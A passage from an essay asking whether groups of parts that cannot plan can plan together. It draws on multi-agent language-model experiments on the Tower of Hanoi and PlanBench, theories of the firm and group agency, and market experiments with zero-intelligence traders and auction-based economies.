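Mondal and colleagues disguised the Tower of Hanoi as a puzzle about moving numbers between three lists, so that GPT-4 could not solve it by recalling a published solution. Other tasks required finding a way through connected rooms. They also used two sets of problems from PlanBench, a standard collection of planning tasks. One set concerns deliveries by truck and aeroplane. The other, Mystery Blocksworld, is a block-stacking task in which misleading words replace the names of the objects and actions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. "Best single prompt" means the better of two prompts that showed GPT-4 worked examples, one with written reasoning and one without.

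| Task | GPT-4, simply asked | GPT-4, best single prompt | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, three disks | 11 | 46 | 74 |
| Tower of Hanoi, four disks | 2 | 5 | 24 |
| Shortest path of four steps | 20 | 47 | 95 |
| Path to the larger of two rewards | 54 | 91 | 100 |
| The same, after one door closes and another opens | 54 | 69 | 85 |
| The same, after the rewards change | 31 | 54 | 48 |
| PlanBench deliveries | 7 | 17 | 24 |
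| PlanBench Mystery Blocksworld | 0.2 | 10.6 | 27.4 |

MAP did better than a single prompt on every task except one, which tested whether the system could revise a plan when the value of its destinations changed. MAP adapted well to a changed map but not to changed rewards.

To see which modules mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time on the three-disk puzzles. The success rate fell from 74% to 50% without the TaskDecomposer, to 32% without the look-ahead, and to 27% without the Monitor, mainly because 31% of the proposed moves were illegal without it. The full system used a lot of computation, averaging about 43 calls to GPT-4 per three-disk puzzle.

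It is less clear that MAP's modules do not plan. The Monitor checks a rule, the Predictor updates three lists, and the Orchestrator compares one position with another, none of which involves planning. But the TaskDecomposer's instructions included a strategy for the puzzle, to clear away any numbers blocking the one that has to move, after first clearing away any numbers blocking those, and so on. The Actor was given complete solutions as examples and instructed to propose moves that would reach the goal as quickly as possible, so it may have looked ahead itself.

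Mondal and colleagues also gave the strategy to a single GPT-4, which partly tested how much of MAP's advantage the strategy explained. The best single-prompt score rose only from 46% to 50%, so most of the advantage must have come from something else. In one run that failed on six of 24 puzzles, they traced all the failures to the TaskDecomposer, the Actor and the Evaluator, the modules whose work comes closest to planning. The Monitor, Predictor and Orchestrator made no mistakes. MAP is therefore good evidence that a group can plan better than its members, but weaker evidence that a group can plan when its members have no ability to plan.

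### A million correct moves

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) divided the puzzle much more finely. Their system, MAKER, solved a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. Each call received the current position and the previous move, but no other history, and returned one move and the resulting position.

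A single model would almost certainly fail at such a long task, even if it rarely made mistakes. If it gets each move right with probability 0.999, it has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 moves and practically no chance of completing a million. MAKER reduces the error rate by asking for the same move several times. It accepts an answer once that answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If each call is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong calls give the same wrong answer (the worst case), the chance of accepting the right move is

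1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

A wrong answer can win only if errors outnumber correct answers by *k*, which quickly becomes unlikely as *k* grows. With *p* at 0.999, a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of completing all the moves correctly. A lead of three, which MAKER used, raises this to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task needs only slightly more voting.

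The calculation assumes that the calls err independently. If every call makes the same mistake on a position, voting selects that mistake. Meyerson and colleagues therefore discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since these often came from calls whose reasoning had gone wrong. Some shared errors remained. Move 10,241 needed 18 votes because several calls misread a list of disks and mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one.

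The researchers put a strategy in every MAKER prompt, so the calls did not have to find one. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg along (left to middle, middle to right, or right to left) if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. A call can follow this rule without comparing where different moves would lead. Each call does predict the next position, but only so that the next call can start from it.

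The rule works only for an even number of disks. With three disks it first moves the small disk to the middle, and after seven legal moves the whole tower stands on the middle peg instead of the right-hand one. Voting would not help, because every call would follow its instructions correctly. The lister, predictor and scorer would not make this mistake, because they choose moves by the positions those moves lead to.

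MAKER thus carries out a plan that it does not make. Meyerson and colleagues say they deliberately separated execution from "insights", their term for finding ideas and strategies. They also report that models usually suggest the same rule when nobody gives them a strategy. A model could therefore have supplied the rule, but then the one call that produced it would have done the planning.

In an early extension, the system also had to work out how to divide a task. Some calls proposed ways to split a problem in two, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the pieces. With enough votes, this version solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones. People no longer have to specify every step, but multiplication doesn't test planning because it doesn't require choosing between actions.

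### Groups in which one part still plans

Splitting an agent into parts can leave all of its planning in one part. An agent needs goals, knowledge of its situation, the ability to act and the ability to plan, and separate parts can supply these. When someone drives with a navigation app, the driver chooses the destination and steers, road sensors report the traffic, and the app plans the route. A company that hires consultants may supply the goal and the staff while the consultants write the plan. In both cases, someone who examined the parts one at a time would find one that plans.

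Some AI systems have this structure. A language model translates a problem from ordinary English into PDDL, a formal language that describes the objects, what each action requires and what it changes. A classical planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions, then finds the plan, so the language model does not have to plan. Researchers are still working on the translation step, and *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a new set of tests for it.

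Another design came out of the view that language models cannot plan. In 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed that a model should only suggest plans, while external checkers look for errors and send faulty plans back for another attempt. This divides the planning between a model that guesses and a checker that works out whether the guess would reach the goal. On a small enough puzzle, even a program that proposed random moves would eventually produce a valid plan with a checker's help, though neither program would plan alone.

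### What single models can now do

Later models have made the view behind that proposal outdated. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models on 360 new problems based on those of the 2023 International Planning Competition. The problems included moving crates, making sandwiches and controlling lifts, and some of the block-stacking problems had hundreds of blocks. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked their finished plans but did not help find them.

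| System | Problems solved | Solved with meaningless names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

In the second version of the test, random strings of letters replaced the names of all objects and actions. This makes no difference to a classical planner, but it stops a language model from relying on what it knows about trucks or blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems than in the first version. It sometimes recognised a puzzle from its structure, so memory may have helped, but it also did well on types of problem that it did not recognise. Corrêa and colleagues note that classical planners still use far less computing power and are better at finding the shortest plan.

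These results weaken the practical case for systems like MAP. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compares single models with a group of agents that translates PlanBench problems into PDDL and solves them. The group raised GPT-5 mini's average from 76.6% to 91.6%. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% with or without the group on four sets of problems, including Mystery Blocksworld, where MAP had scored 27.4%.

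MAP's results still show that the arrangement of modules can improve planning. But anyone who built MAP today from frontier models would be combining six planners. To test groups of parts that do not plan, researchers would have to use small models or simple programs, and first check that each part fails at planning on its own.

### When division makes planning worse

Dividing a task can also make performance worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares single language-model agents with groups of agents on several kinds of task. Groups did up to 80.8% better than a single agent on a financial reasoning task that splits easily into pieces, but up to 70% worse on sequential planning. These are relative changes, so if a single agent scored 50 points on each task, the groups would score about 90 and 15.

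This is probably because the pieces of a financial analysis do not depend much on each other. One agent can study a company's costs while another studies its sales. In a plan, the ninth step depends on what the first eight have changed, so an agent working on it needs to know about all of them. The Tower of Hanoi is also sequential, but MAKER could divide it into single moves because the whole position fits into one short message. The full state of a building project, including what each supplier has promised and which designs the architect has rejected, is much harder to write down.

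The same comparison found that mistakes spread further in groups with no central check on the members' work. Using a group also helped less when a single agent was good at the task. These agents could plan to some extent, so the results do not directly measure what happens when parts that do not plan divide the work. But such parts depend even more on how they are connected, since none of them can detect that the overall plan has stopped making sense.

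Cemri and colleagues looked more closely at how groups of language models fail. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they collected more than 1,600 records of runs on seven systems and identified 14 types of failure. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which describes an analysis of just over 200 records, gives the shares of three broader groups:

| Source of failure | Share | What it might look like in the Hanoi example |
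|---|---|---|
| Specification | 41.77% | The scorer's instructions name the wrong peg |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.94% | The predictor lists disks from the bottom up, and the lister reads them from the top down |
| Checking the result | 21.30% | The scaffold stops although the tower is unfinished |

The percentages are shares of the failures, not failure rates. Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not solve all these problems, because even an organisation of capable people can fail if it is badly structured.

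Some systems fail because of badly formatted output, a much more basic problem than bad planning. *MASLab* (2025) examined the errors of AgentVerse, a system in which language models recruit other models to work on a question. When AgentVerse ran on a fairly small model, 52.89% of its errors on one set of exam questions were format errors, meaning that it gave no final answer because a model's output was not in the form the next step required. One misplaced bracket can stop the plan if the system cannot reject the output and try again. MAKER could discard a badly formatted answer and request another, because each call covered only one move.

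A designer can also avoid these failures by not dividing the work. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a comparison by Xu and colleagues in which single agents often matched or beat groups with the same tools and information, and cost much less to run.

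## Firms: decisions made by rules and offices

A single agent can often match a group on one task, but no single person could make all the decisions in a large company. Companies divided their decisions long before anyone wrote a scaffold, mostly through rules, forms and offices. Some philosophers argue that a company organized this way is a group agent, with intentions that its staff need not share. If those intentions come from the procedures, an automated corporation (a business run wholly or almost wholly by AI systems) might plan in the same way even if none of its programs could. But the procedures in today's companies may work because the people following them can plan.

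### Direction without a central plan

Ronald Coase asked in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) why firms exist. Economists usually explained coordination in terms of prices. If copper becomes expensive, manufacturers use less of it without anyone telling them to. Inside a firm, however, a worker moves to another department because a manager tells her to. Coase regarded prices and managers' instructions as alternative ways to coordinate production. Buying every piece of work on the market would mean finding out prices and negotiating a contract each time. An employment contract replaces many such deals with one, in which the worker agrees to follow instructions within limits.

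Coase put an "entrepreneur-co-ordinator" in charge of the firm, which suggests a central planner. In Herbert Simon's *Administrative Behavior* (1947), decision-making is more spread out. Simon treated a decision as a conclusion that someone draws from premises. Some premises are factual, such as a sales forecast, and others set an aim, such as a profit target. Whoever signs an order has usually received most of the premises from other people, so Simon thought almost no decision in an organisation was one person's work.

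Many of these decisions follow fixed rules. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described a computer model of pricing in a department store. One of the store's rules was to divide an item's cost by 0.6 and move to the nearest price ending in 95 cents, so an item that cost $4 sold for $6.95. The model predicted about 95% of a sample of nearly 200 regular prices to the penny. A simple program could therefore have done this part of the job, but it would not have replaced any planning, because the rule doesn't estimate how many customers will pay $6.95. Cyert and March thought firms often avoid long-range prediction and deal with problems as they come up.

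Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter went further in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They argued that a firm stores most of its knowledge in its routines, meaning its regular ways of doing things. Each worker needs to know her own job and recognise the messages that call for it. A firm can therefore carry out a procedure that nobody in it could describe in full.

### One order, four offices

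Suppose that the garden-pump wholesaler employs people instead of programs, and that they follow these rules for new products:

1. When ten shops ask for a product within a month, the sales desk opens a file. It enters the expected selling price and a quantity of 20 for each shop that asked.
2. Finance sets the most that the firm will pay, which is 70% of the selling price.
3. The workshop runs 20 samples from each supplier for a week, and rejects the supplier if more than one sample fails.
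4. Purchasing orders from the cheapest remaining supplier within the price limit.
5. An order above €15,000 needs the director's signature.

In April, twelve shops ask for a solar-powered pump that would sell for €90. Finance sets a limit of €63 per pump. Three suppliers offer it at €52, €58 and €66, but three of the 20 samples from the cheapest supplier fail, so purchasing orders 240 pumps at €58. The order totals €13,920, which is too small to go to the director.

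The sales clerk does not know the price limit, the technician does not know what the pumps cost, and nobody in finance has seen a pump. The purchasing clerk sees that the workshop rejected the cheapest supplier, but she would have obeyed the rejection whatever the reason. Still, the firm avoided the €52 pumps because they would probably have broken in customers' ponds. It would have bought them if they had passed the test.

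This is the same modest kind of planning that the four pump programs did. The workshop's test gives a rough prediction of what each purchase would lead to, the rules rank the purchases, and the order depends on both. A program could do each office's work if the workshop had a test bench that recorded failures.

### French on corporate intentions

In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), the philosopher Peter French used procedures like this to argue that a corporation can have intentions. He called the procedure a corporation's internal decision structure. It consists of a chart of offices and levels of authority, and rules, usually part of the corporation's policy, for recognising when a decision belongs to the corporation. French says that when people in the right offices follow the procedure and the result fits the policy, observers can correctly describe what happened as the corporation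 acting for its own reasons.

His example is the oil company Gulf Oil joining a uranium cartel. One executive might vote to join to please the chairman, and another to protect his bonus. Those motives explain the votes, but the corporation's reason could be higher profits, if its policy and the reports to the board support that reason. A policy can also outlast everyone who voted for it. Morrison and Mota similarly use the term "corporate mind" for a set of long-lived beliefs and intentions that drives what an organisation does. These beliefs and intentions would give a planning collective its stable objective.

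French wanted to show that corporations are morally responsible, which requires more than planning. His argument also assumes that a firm's structure produces its decisions. If the wholesaler's managers choose a supplier over lunch and fill in the forms afterwards, the forms record a reason that had no effect on the order. If finance lowered the limit to €55 and purchasing still ordered the €58 pumps, the procedure would not be controlling the orders. Legal personhood is even weaker evidence that a firm plans, since a shell company with no staff is also a legal person.

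### Three programs and an inconsistent vote

The wholesaler's offices each handle a different question, so they cannot contradict one another. But firms also have boards and committees whose members all judge the same questions, which makes it much harder for the group to have a coherent view.

Suppose three programs vote on whether to buy from a supplier. Each applies the rule that the firm should buy if and only if the supplier is reliable and the price is within the limit. Program A looks at delivery records and today's price. Program B predicts that the exchange rate will push the price over the limit. Program C has found complaints from other customers.

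| | The supplier is reliable | The price is within the limit | Buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | yes | yes | yes |
| Program B | yes | no | no |
| Program C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each program is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts, where judges must decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant broke it, and whether the defendant is therefore liable. List and Pettit call the general form the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002).

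In one of their examples, three workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work, and they can afford the loss of pay. Each worker doubts a different one of these premises, so each premise passes by two votes to one even though all three workers oppose the purchase.

The dilemma can also arise over a series of votes. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must vote on whether to cut other spending, and a majority may well refuse. A firm that plans in stages has the same difficulty, since a later majority may reject what earlier decisions require.

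### The impossibility theorem

Changing the size of the majority does not remove the problem. List and Pettit prove a theorem about all procedures that turn the judgments of at least two members into judgments of the group. The questions must include two separate propositions, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. The theorem concerns procedures with three properties:

- *Universal domain*: the procedure works for every possible combination of members' views, as long as each member's own views are rational.
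- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which member holds which views.
- *Systematicity*: the group's view on a proposition depends only on the members' views on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

No procedure with all three properties always gives the group rational views. In this theorem, views are rational if they are complete (they include each proposition or its denial), consistent (they never include both) and deductively closed (they include everything on the list that follows from them).

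The three programs show why. Two accept "reliable", two accept "within the limit", and two accept "do not buy". Because these three propositions have equal support, anonymity and systematicity require the group to treat them alike. If the group accepts all three, it contradicts itself, since the first two imply that it should buy. If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept "buy". But "buy" implies that the supplier is reliable, which the group has rejected. Adding members in pairs, one who accepts both premises and one who rejects both, extends the argument to any larger odd number of members. With an even number, the members can split equally between "buy" and "do not buy", so the group has to accept both or neither.

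The proof applies to any parts that give consistent yes-or-no answers to connected questions, whether or not those parts are people or have goals. Systematicity is the most debatable condition, as List and Pettit acknowledge, and later theorems replace it with weaker conditions.

### Six ways out, and what they cost

A group can escape by giving up any one of the three properties, or by settling for views that are not fully rational.

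| What the group gives up | What it does | Result for the three programs |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Relies on members' views forming an orderly pattern | No help, because these views do not |
| Anonymity | Lets one program decide | Buys if A decides, but not if B or C does |
| Systematicity | Votes on the premises and infers the conclusion | Buys |
| Completeness | Accepts only what has very strong support | Has no view on any of the questions |
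| Consistency | Accepts the majority views and all that follows from them | Accepts both "buy" and "do not buy" |
| Deductive closure | Accepts the majority views and ignores what follows | Accepts both premises and still does not buy |

In the orderly pattern in the first row, the members can be lined up so that, on every question, all those who say yes are at one end. If program C also rated the price too high, the order A, B, C would run from most lenient to strictest. The majority would then always agree with B, the middle program, so its decisions would be consistent because B's are. Discussion may bring people closer to this pattern, but a firm cannot rely on that.

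Companies commonly give one member authority. The directors can settle conflicts between decisions, unless the shareholders revolt. Requiring very strong support also keeps a group consistent. With *k* questions, more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members have to agree, which means all three programs in this case and more than 90% of the members for ten questions. A group that needed so much agreement could seldom act. List and Pettit consider the last two ways out unattractive, because such irrational views could hardly guide action.

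Deciding by premises is often the most practical choice, but it means that the firm buys although two of its three programs are against buying. The three majority views contradict one another, so any complete and consistent set of views must depart from the majority somewhere. If the firm follows the vote against buying, it has to conclude that the supplier is unreliable or the price is too high, although a majority of the programs rejects each of those claims. The conflict would be greatest in the workers' company, where deciding by premises would commit the company to a purchase that every worker opposes.

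This is the basis for saying that a group can have a mind of its own. List and Pettit point out in *Group Agency* that, under the premise procedure, the members' views on the conclusion are neither needed nor sufficient to determine the group's view. Pettit (2003) had already argued in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that groups organised in such ways are intentional subjects.

A group can make consistent judgments without planning. It can judge that a supplier is reliable, for example, without predicting what buying from it would achieve. The procedure comes closer to planning when the premises concern consequences and different members judge different premises, as List and Pettit allow in the book. One program might judge whether pumps ordered today will arrive before June, and another whether shops will want 400 pumps in June. If both answer yes, the firm can use a rule to combine their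 answers and act on the conclusion that ordering 400 pumps today will lead to 400 sales in June, though neither program reached that conclusion.

However, the premises have to be logically independent, or the dilemma can return among them. Members may also disagree about which questions come first. Human members can cheat, too. If B were a manager who opposed the purchase, she could falsely vote that the supplier was unreliable, and the firm would not buy. She would have to predict the effect of her vote to do this, so a program that only looks up delivery records would not try it.

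### Whether the intention belongs to the firm

Bratman extended his account of plans to institutions in *Shared and Institutional Agency* (2022). On this account, an institution has rules of procedure that enough of its members are committed to, while others may follow them only for the pay or to avoid trouble. An institutional intention is an output of such a procedure that functions as a plan, for instance by ruling out later conflicting decisions. The members do not have to share the intention, and the institution does not need the wide web of beliefs and desires that a person has. A wholesaler could intend to stock solar pumps without having a view on most other things.

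Bratman's account suits narrow systems in this respect, but in it the rules exist because people plan to follow them and expect others to do the same. Pettit's *Five elements of group agency* (2023) similarly lists the members' intentional acquiescence among the requirements for a group agent. Programs run the procedure but do not acquiesce in anything. If acquiescence is needed only to ensure that the members do their parts, then code can replace it.

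Kirk Ludwig denies that groups are agents in addition to their members. In *From Plural to Institutional Agency* (2017), he analyses statements about what institutions do as statements about what individuals do in their roles. On his account, "The wholesaler ordered 240 pumps" is true because a clerk sent an order and other people accept that an order from someone in her position commits the firm.

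Doubts of this kind have continued. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, argues that groups consist only of individuals who coordinate their intentions. She draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who distinguishes people hunting an antelope together, who share a goal, from people running to the same shelter in a storm, who do not. Even the hunters, in her view, do not form an additional entity. She makes three main points against List and Pettit:

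- Talking about a group as one agent may be convenient, but convenience does not prove that the agent exists. The gas laws are simpler than a description of every particle, yet physicists can derive them from the behaviour of the particles.
- The impossibility theorem shows that a group has failed to form a view. When the members go along with some result anyway, this does not create a new mind.
- Holding companies responsible is a practical arrangement. When US regulators fined Facebook about $5 billion over privacy violations, the cost could fall on employees and investors who had done nothing wrong.

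The last point matters for blame but has little to do with planning. The comparison with gases does not rule out group agents, because a gas has a temperature even though physicists can explain it by the motion of particles. List and Pettit agree that a group's attitudes depend entirely on what its members contribute. On the second point, Spiegel is right that the theorem does not produce a mind, but members who go along with a result may still disagree with it. To predict what the three programs will buy, an observer needs to know that the firm decides by premises, because a list of each program's opinion on buying would give the wrong answer.

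A purely individual account is also harder to apply to automated firms. Ludwig and Spiegel can explain a human firm's plan by the plans and intentions of the people in it, but if programs that do not plan held all the offices, there would be no such plans. One could refer instead to the owners and programmers, who set up the system and agreed to be bound by its orders. However, like the author of the pump scaffold, they need not have planned any particular purchase. Even if one said that the firm has no intentions, only a procedure that selects actions by their predicted results, following that procedure would still be planning in Carlsmith's sense.

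### People repair the rules

Human firms are nevertheless weak evidence for what parts that do not plan can do together. Unlike neurons or narrow programs, the members of a firm can plan, and they do so at work all the time, often when no rule requires it.

Suppose the solar pumps at €58 all run for the full week but become too hot to touch. The workshop's form has a box for failures but none for heat. A technician who could think about children playing near a pond would call purchasing, and the firm would cancel the order. A program that counted failures would record none and pass the pumps, and the firm would sell a dangerous product even though every office had followed its instructions.

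Trade unions have long made use of this gap between rules and work. In a work-to-rule, employees do only what the rules require, and the service often slows down badly. The threat works because written procedures don't contain everything a firm needs. In a study of university housing published in 2000, Martha Feldman found that staff kept changing their routines as they worked. When something went wrong on the day students moved in, for example, they changed the arrangements for later years. The rules for a single year would not have shown that staff kept improving them.

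A critic can therefore say that the firm's members do the planning and the procedures only help them coordinate. This is partly true. The purchase of the solar pumps shows that offices can reach a sensible decision without anyone comparing all the options, but someone had to write the rules, and someone has to notice when they stop working. In some firms, one manager does nearly all the planning and the offices carry out her instructions.

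A firm can fix some problems by rule. Cyert and March describe how a problem triggers a search for a solution, usually close to where the problem appeared, and Nelson and Winter describe routines for changing other routines. The wholesaler could have a rule that doubles the length of the workshop test whenever customers return more than 5% of a product. Programs could follow this rule without planning. But the rule takes effect only after customers have found the fault, and a longer test would still not measure heat.

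A more elaborate system could propose new rules, test them on old purchasing files, and keep the ones that would have earned the most. This resembles the search in the Tower of Hanoi, with purchasing rules in place of moves, so parts that do not plan could carry it out. The search could use only what the files contain. If nobody had recorded a pump's temperature, the search could not discover that the temperature matters.

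### What would survive without the people

If a firm replaced its staff with programs that do not plan, it would keep only the functions that come from its procedures rather than from the people who carry them out.

| Function | Where it mainly lies | Would it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Sending each fact to the office that needs it | Forms and channels | Yes |
| Keeping joint judgments consistent | The rule for combining votes | Yes, and no member would vote tactically |
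| Comparing options by their predicted results | Rules that combine forecasts, limits and tests | Yes, if the rules cover the options |
| Holding to a plan | Records, and rules that block conflicting orders | Yes |
| Remembering how to do the work | Files, but also habits and skills | Only what someone has turned into code |
| Making sense of vague instructions | Members | Mostly not |
| Noticing what no form asks about | Members | No |
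| Repairing the rules | Members, and some rules for changing rules | Only for problems that somebody foresaw |

An automated wholesaler could therefore keep the first three conditions for planning (a model, an objective, and choices that depend on both) but lose much of the fourth, suitable revision in new circumstances. Its orders might be the same as before in an ordinary month. Unless its owners had kept a few people to inspect the pumps, they would notice the difference when a product failed in a way the workshop had never tested for.

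## Markets: decisions made by prices and auctions

A market works without forms or offices to process them, and it often handles surprises well when a firm's written rules fail. Coase treated prices as the alternative to a manager's instructions. It is less clear whether prices can also replace a manager's planning, because the buyers and sellers in an ordinary market can plan.

### What a price passes on

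Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that the knowledge an economy needs never exists in one place. This knowledge includes facts about particular times and places, such as a half-empty ship, an idle machine or a surplus in a warehouse. A central planner who turned such facts into statistics would lose the details that matter for each decision. The person on the spot knows those details but not what is happening elsewhere, and prices summarize that information.

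In Hayek's example, the price of tin rises because a mine closes or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal. Users of tin do not need to know which happened. They see the higher price and use less tin or switch to a substitute. The substitute then becomes more expensive, its own users cut back, and the adjustment spreads to people who have no connection with tin. Hayek compared the result to what a single mind might have worked out if it had all the information, though he thought that real adjustments were never perfect.

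He did not conclude that the market is such a mind. He described competition as "decentralized planning by many separate persons", each with ends that only that person can rank. In the second volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1976), he argued that a household or a firm directs its resources by one ranking of ends, whereas a market order has no such ranking and serves people who need not agree about what matters. He called this order a "catallaxy" so that readers would stop thinking of it as a large household.

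In Hayek's account, a market has no objective of its own, and its members do the planning. Some later researchers built markets whose traders had no intelligence, and others gave the whole market a single goal.

### Traders that bid at random

In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder published an experiment in which "zero-intelligence" programs replaced human traders. The market was a continuous double auction. In this kind of auction, buyers can announce bids and sellers asking prices at any time, and a trade takes place as soon as a bid and an asking price meet. Each buyer had a value for the goods and each seller had a cost. The programs picked prices at random, had no memory and did not learn.

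Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, which is the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieve. If a seller whose cost is 60 sells to a buyer whose value is 100, the trade creates a gain of 40, whatever the price. If a seller whose cost is 150 sells to a buyer whose value is 50, the trade creates a loss of 100. Programs that could name any price made many loss-making trades, and their efficiency ranged from about 49% to 90% across five markets. Gode and Sunder then added what they called a budget constraint, so that no buyer could bid above its value and no seller could ask for less than its cost. Efficiency rose to between 97% and 99.9%. Human traders in the same five markets achieved between 90% and 100%.

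The constraint works so well because it ensures that every trade creates a gain. In addition, a program that can bid anything up to 150 will usually outbid one that can bid only up to 60, so the goods tend to go to the buyers who value them most, even though no program has that as a goal.

*Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that random traders come close to the theoretical equilibrium price, on average, only when supply and demand have roughly symmetrical shapes. Suppose ten sellers can each supply a pump at a cost of €50, and five buyers each value a pump at €100. Sellers competing for the business would undercut one another until the price was close to €50. Random sellers ask any price above €50 and random buyers bid any price up to €100, so the average price ends up well above €50. All five buyers still get a pump, so the result is fully efficient even though the price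 is far from equilibrium. Cliff and Bruten gave their traders a simple form of learning, which brought prices much closer to those of human traders.

Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that the random traders' prices do not settle even in Gode and Sunder's own markets. In a typical trading period, the standard deviation of prices was 8.53 when random programs traded and 1.70 when people did. It was 1.74 in a model whose traders use past bids to learn which offers others are likely to accept. This matters for Hayek's argument because a tin user who saw one of the random traders' prices would learn little about how scarce tin was.

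They also reject the name "budget constraint". A market can stop people from spending money they do not have, but it cannot stop a buyer with enough money from paying more for a pump than it is worth to her. The rule describes a trader who never accepts a loss, so in their view Gode and Sunder were wrong to credit the rules of the market alone. This is a good objection to Gode and Sunder's claim about markets, but a program can reject losing trades without planning.

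*Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* repeats the experiment and finds that the high efficiency depends on an overlooked trading rule. In the original, each trade cancelled all other standing offers, so every trader soon drew a new price. Without this rule, a buyer with a high value who happened to bid low could remain stuck with that bid. Sunder (2022), in *Importance of Being Intelligent*, accepts that some but not all market outcomes depend on how intelligent the traders are.

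Even at 99% efficiency, the random traders only share out goods that already exist. Planning often requires a step that looks useless until a later step builds on it, like moving the small disk off the right peg in the Tower of Hanoi. A program that never accepts an immediate loss has no reason to take such a step unless somebody pays it to.

### An economy that learned to stack blocks

Eric Baum, a computer scientist, designed markets in which programs that act later pay those that acted earlier. Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* introduced Hayek, a system of simple programs that trade the right to act. Its test was a version of Blocks World in which it had to copy a stack of coloured blocks using blocks jumbled across three other stacks. It could move only the top block of a stack, so reaching a buried block could take a long series of moves. An early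 version could solve problems of any size, according to Baum's *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (1999), but it needed rewards for partial progress.

Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, paid a reward only for a finished copy. They started from random computer code and ran a series of auctions:

1. Each program simulates its own moves on the current blocks and calculates a number, which serves as an estimate of what the resulting position is worth.
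2. It bids that number, or all its money if it has less.
3. The highest bidder pays its bid to the winner of the previous auction and makes its moves.
4. It collects any reward, and then the winning bid in the next auction.

Rich programs produce mutated copies of themselves and take a share of the copies' profits. Programs that lose their starting capital disappear.

After training, the economy contained at least a thousand programs, which Baum and Durdanovic sorted into three types. "Cleaners" remove wrong blocks from the copy, "stackers" add blocks to it, and "closers" declare the job finished. Most bids rise with the number of correct blocks that the program's moves would leave. When a wrong block lies near the bottom of the copy, no stacker can increase that number, so the stackers all bid low and a cleaner wins. Once the wrong blocks are gone, the stacker that would add the most correct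 blocks wins. This continues until neither cleaners nor stackers can improve the copy, and a closer wins. Hundreds of programs may act in turn, in a different order for each puzzle.

The best run solved almost 90% of puzzles with 200 blocks in the template, using a built-in function that counted the correct blocks. Without the function, Hayek could copy stacks of about 50 blocks. The other learning methods that Baum and Durdanovic tried managed at most eight, even with the function. Baum and Durdanovic had less success with Rubik's cube, where one version of Hayek got about ten of the small cubes into place and then stopped improving.

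This division of labour is close to that of the three Hanoi programs. Each bidder predicts only the result of its own course of action, and only the auction compares the alternatives. But the economy predicts only as far ahead as the winning program's moves, and relies on the bids for everything after that. It fails, for example, when the next block it needs lies under five or ten others and no single program can make visible progress towards it.

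The payment rules mattered a great deal. When Baum and Durdanovic picked the winner by lottery, with better odds for higher bids, the economy never solved puzzles with more than six blocks. When they let money appear from nowhere, the programs found ways to collect it and stopped solving the hard puzzles.

### How a resale price carries value backwards

Baum noticed that a program should bid what its action is worth, counting all the rewards that follow. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, designed an auction that gives each bidder a reason to do so. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by bidding more or less than the prize is worth to them. Chang and colleagues also included at least two copies of every bidder.

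Suppose a shop auctions its broken fountain pumps to programs. *Scrappers* can sell a broken pump as scrap metal for €4. *Repairers* can mend a broken pump but earn nothing from the mending itself. *Sellers* can sell a repaired pump to a customer for €10. There are two copies of each program, and the program that wins a repaired pump pays the repairer that mended it.

| Item for sale | Bids | Winner pays | Winner then receives |
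|---|---|---|---|
| Broken pump | repairers €10 each, scrappers €4 each | €10 to the shop | €10 from a seller |
| Repaired pump | sellers €10 each | €10 to the repairer | €10 from a customer |

The table is easiest to follow from the bottom. A repaired pump is worth €10 to either seller, so both bid €10 and the winner pays the other's bid. A repairer can therefore resell a repaired pump for €10, so a broken one is worth €10 to it. The scrappers offer only €4 and lose. The group has turned down €4 now for €10 later, although the repairers know nothing about customers and the sellers know nothing about scrap.

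Dynamic programming, a standard method for planning over many steps, gets the same answer. It starts at the end, records what each final position is worth, and works backwards with the Bellman equation:

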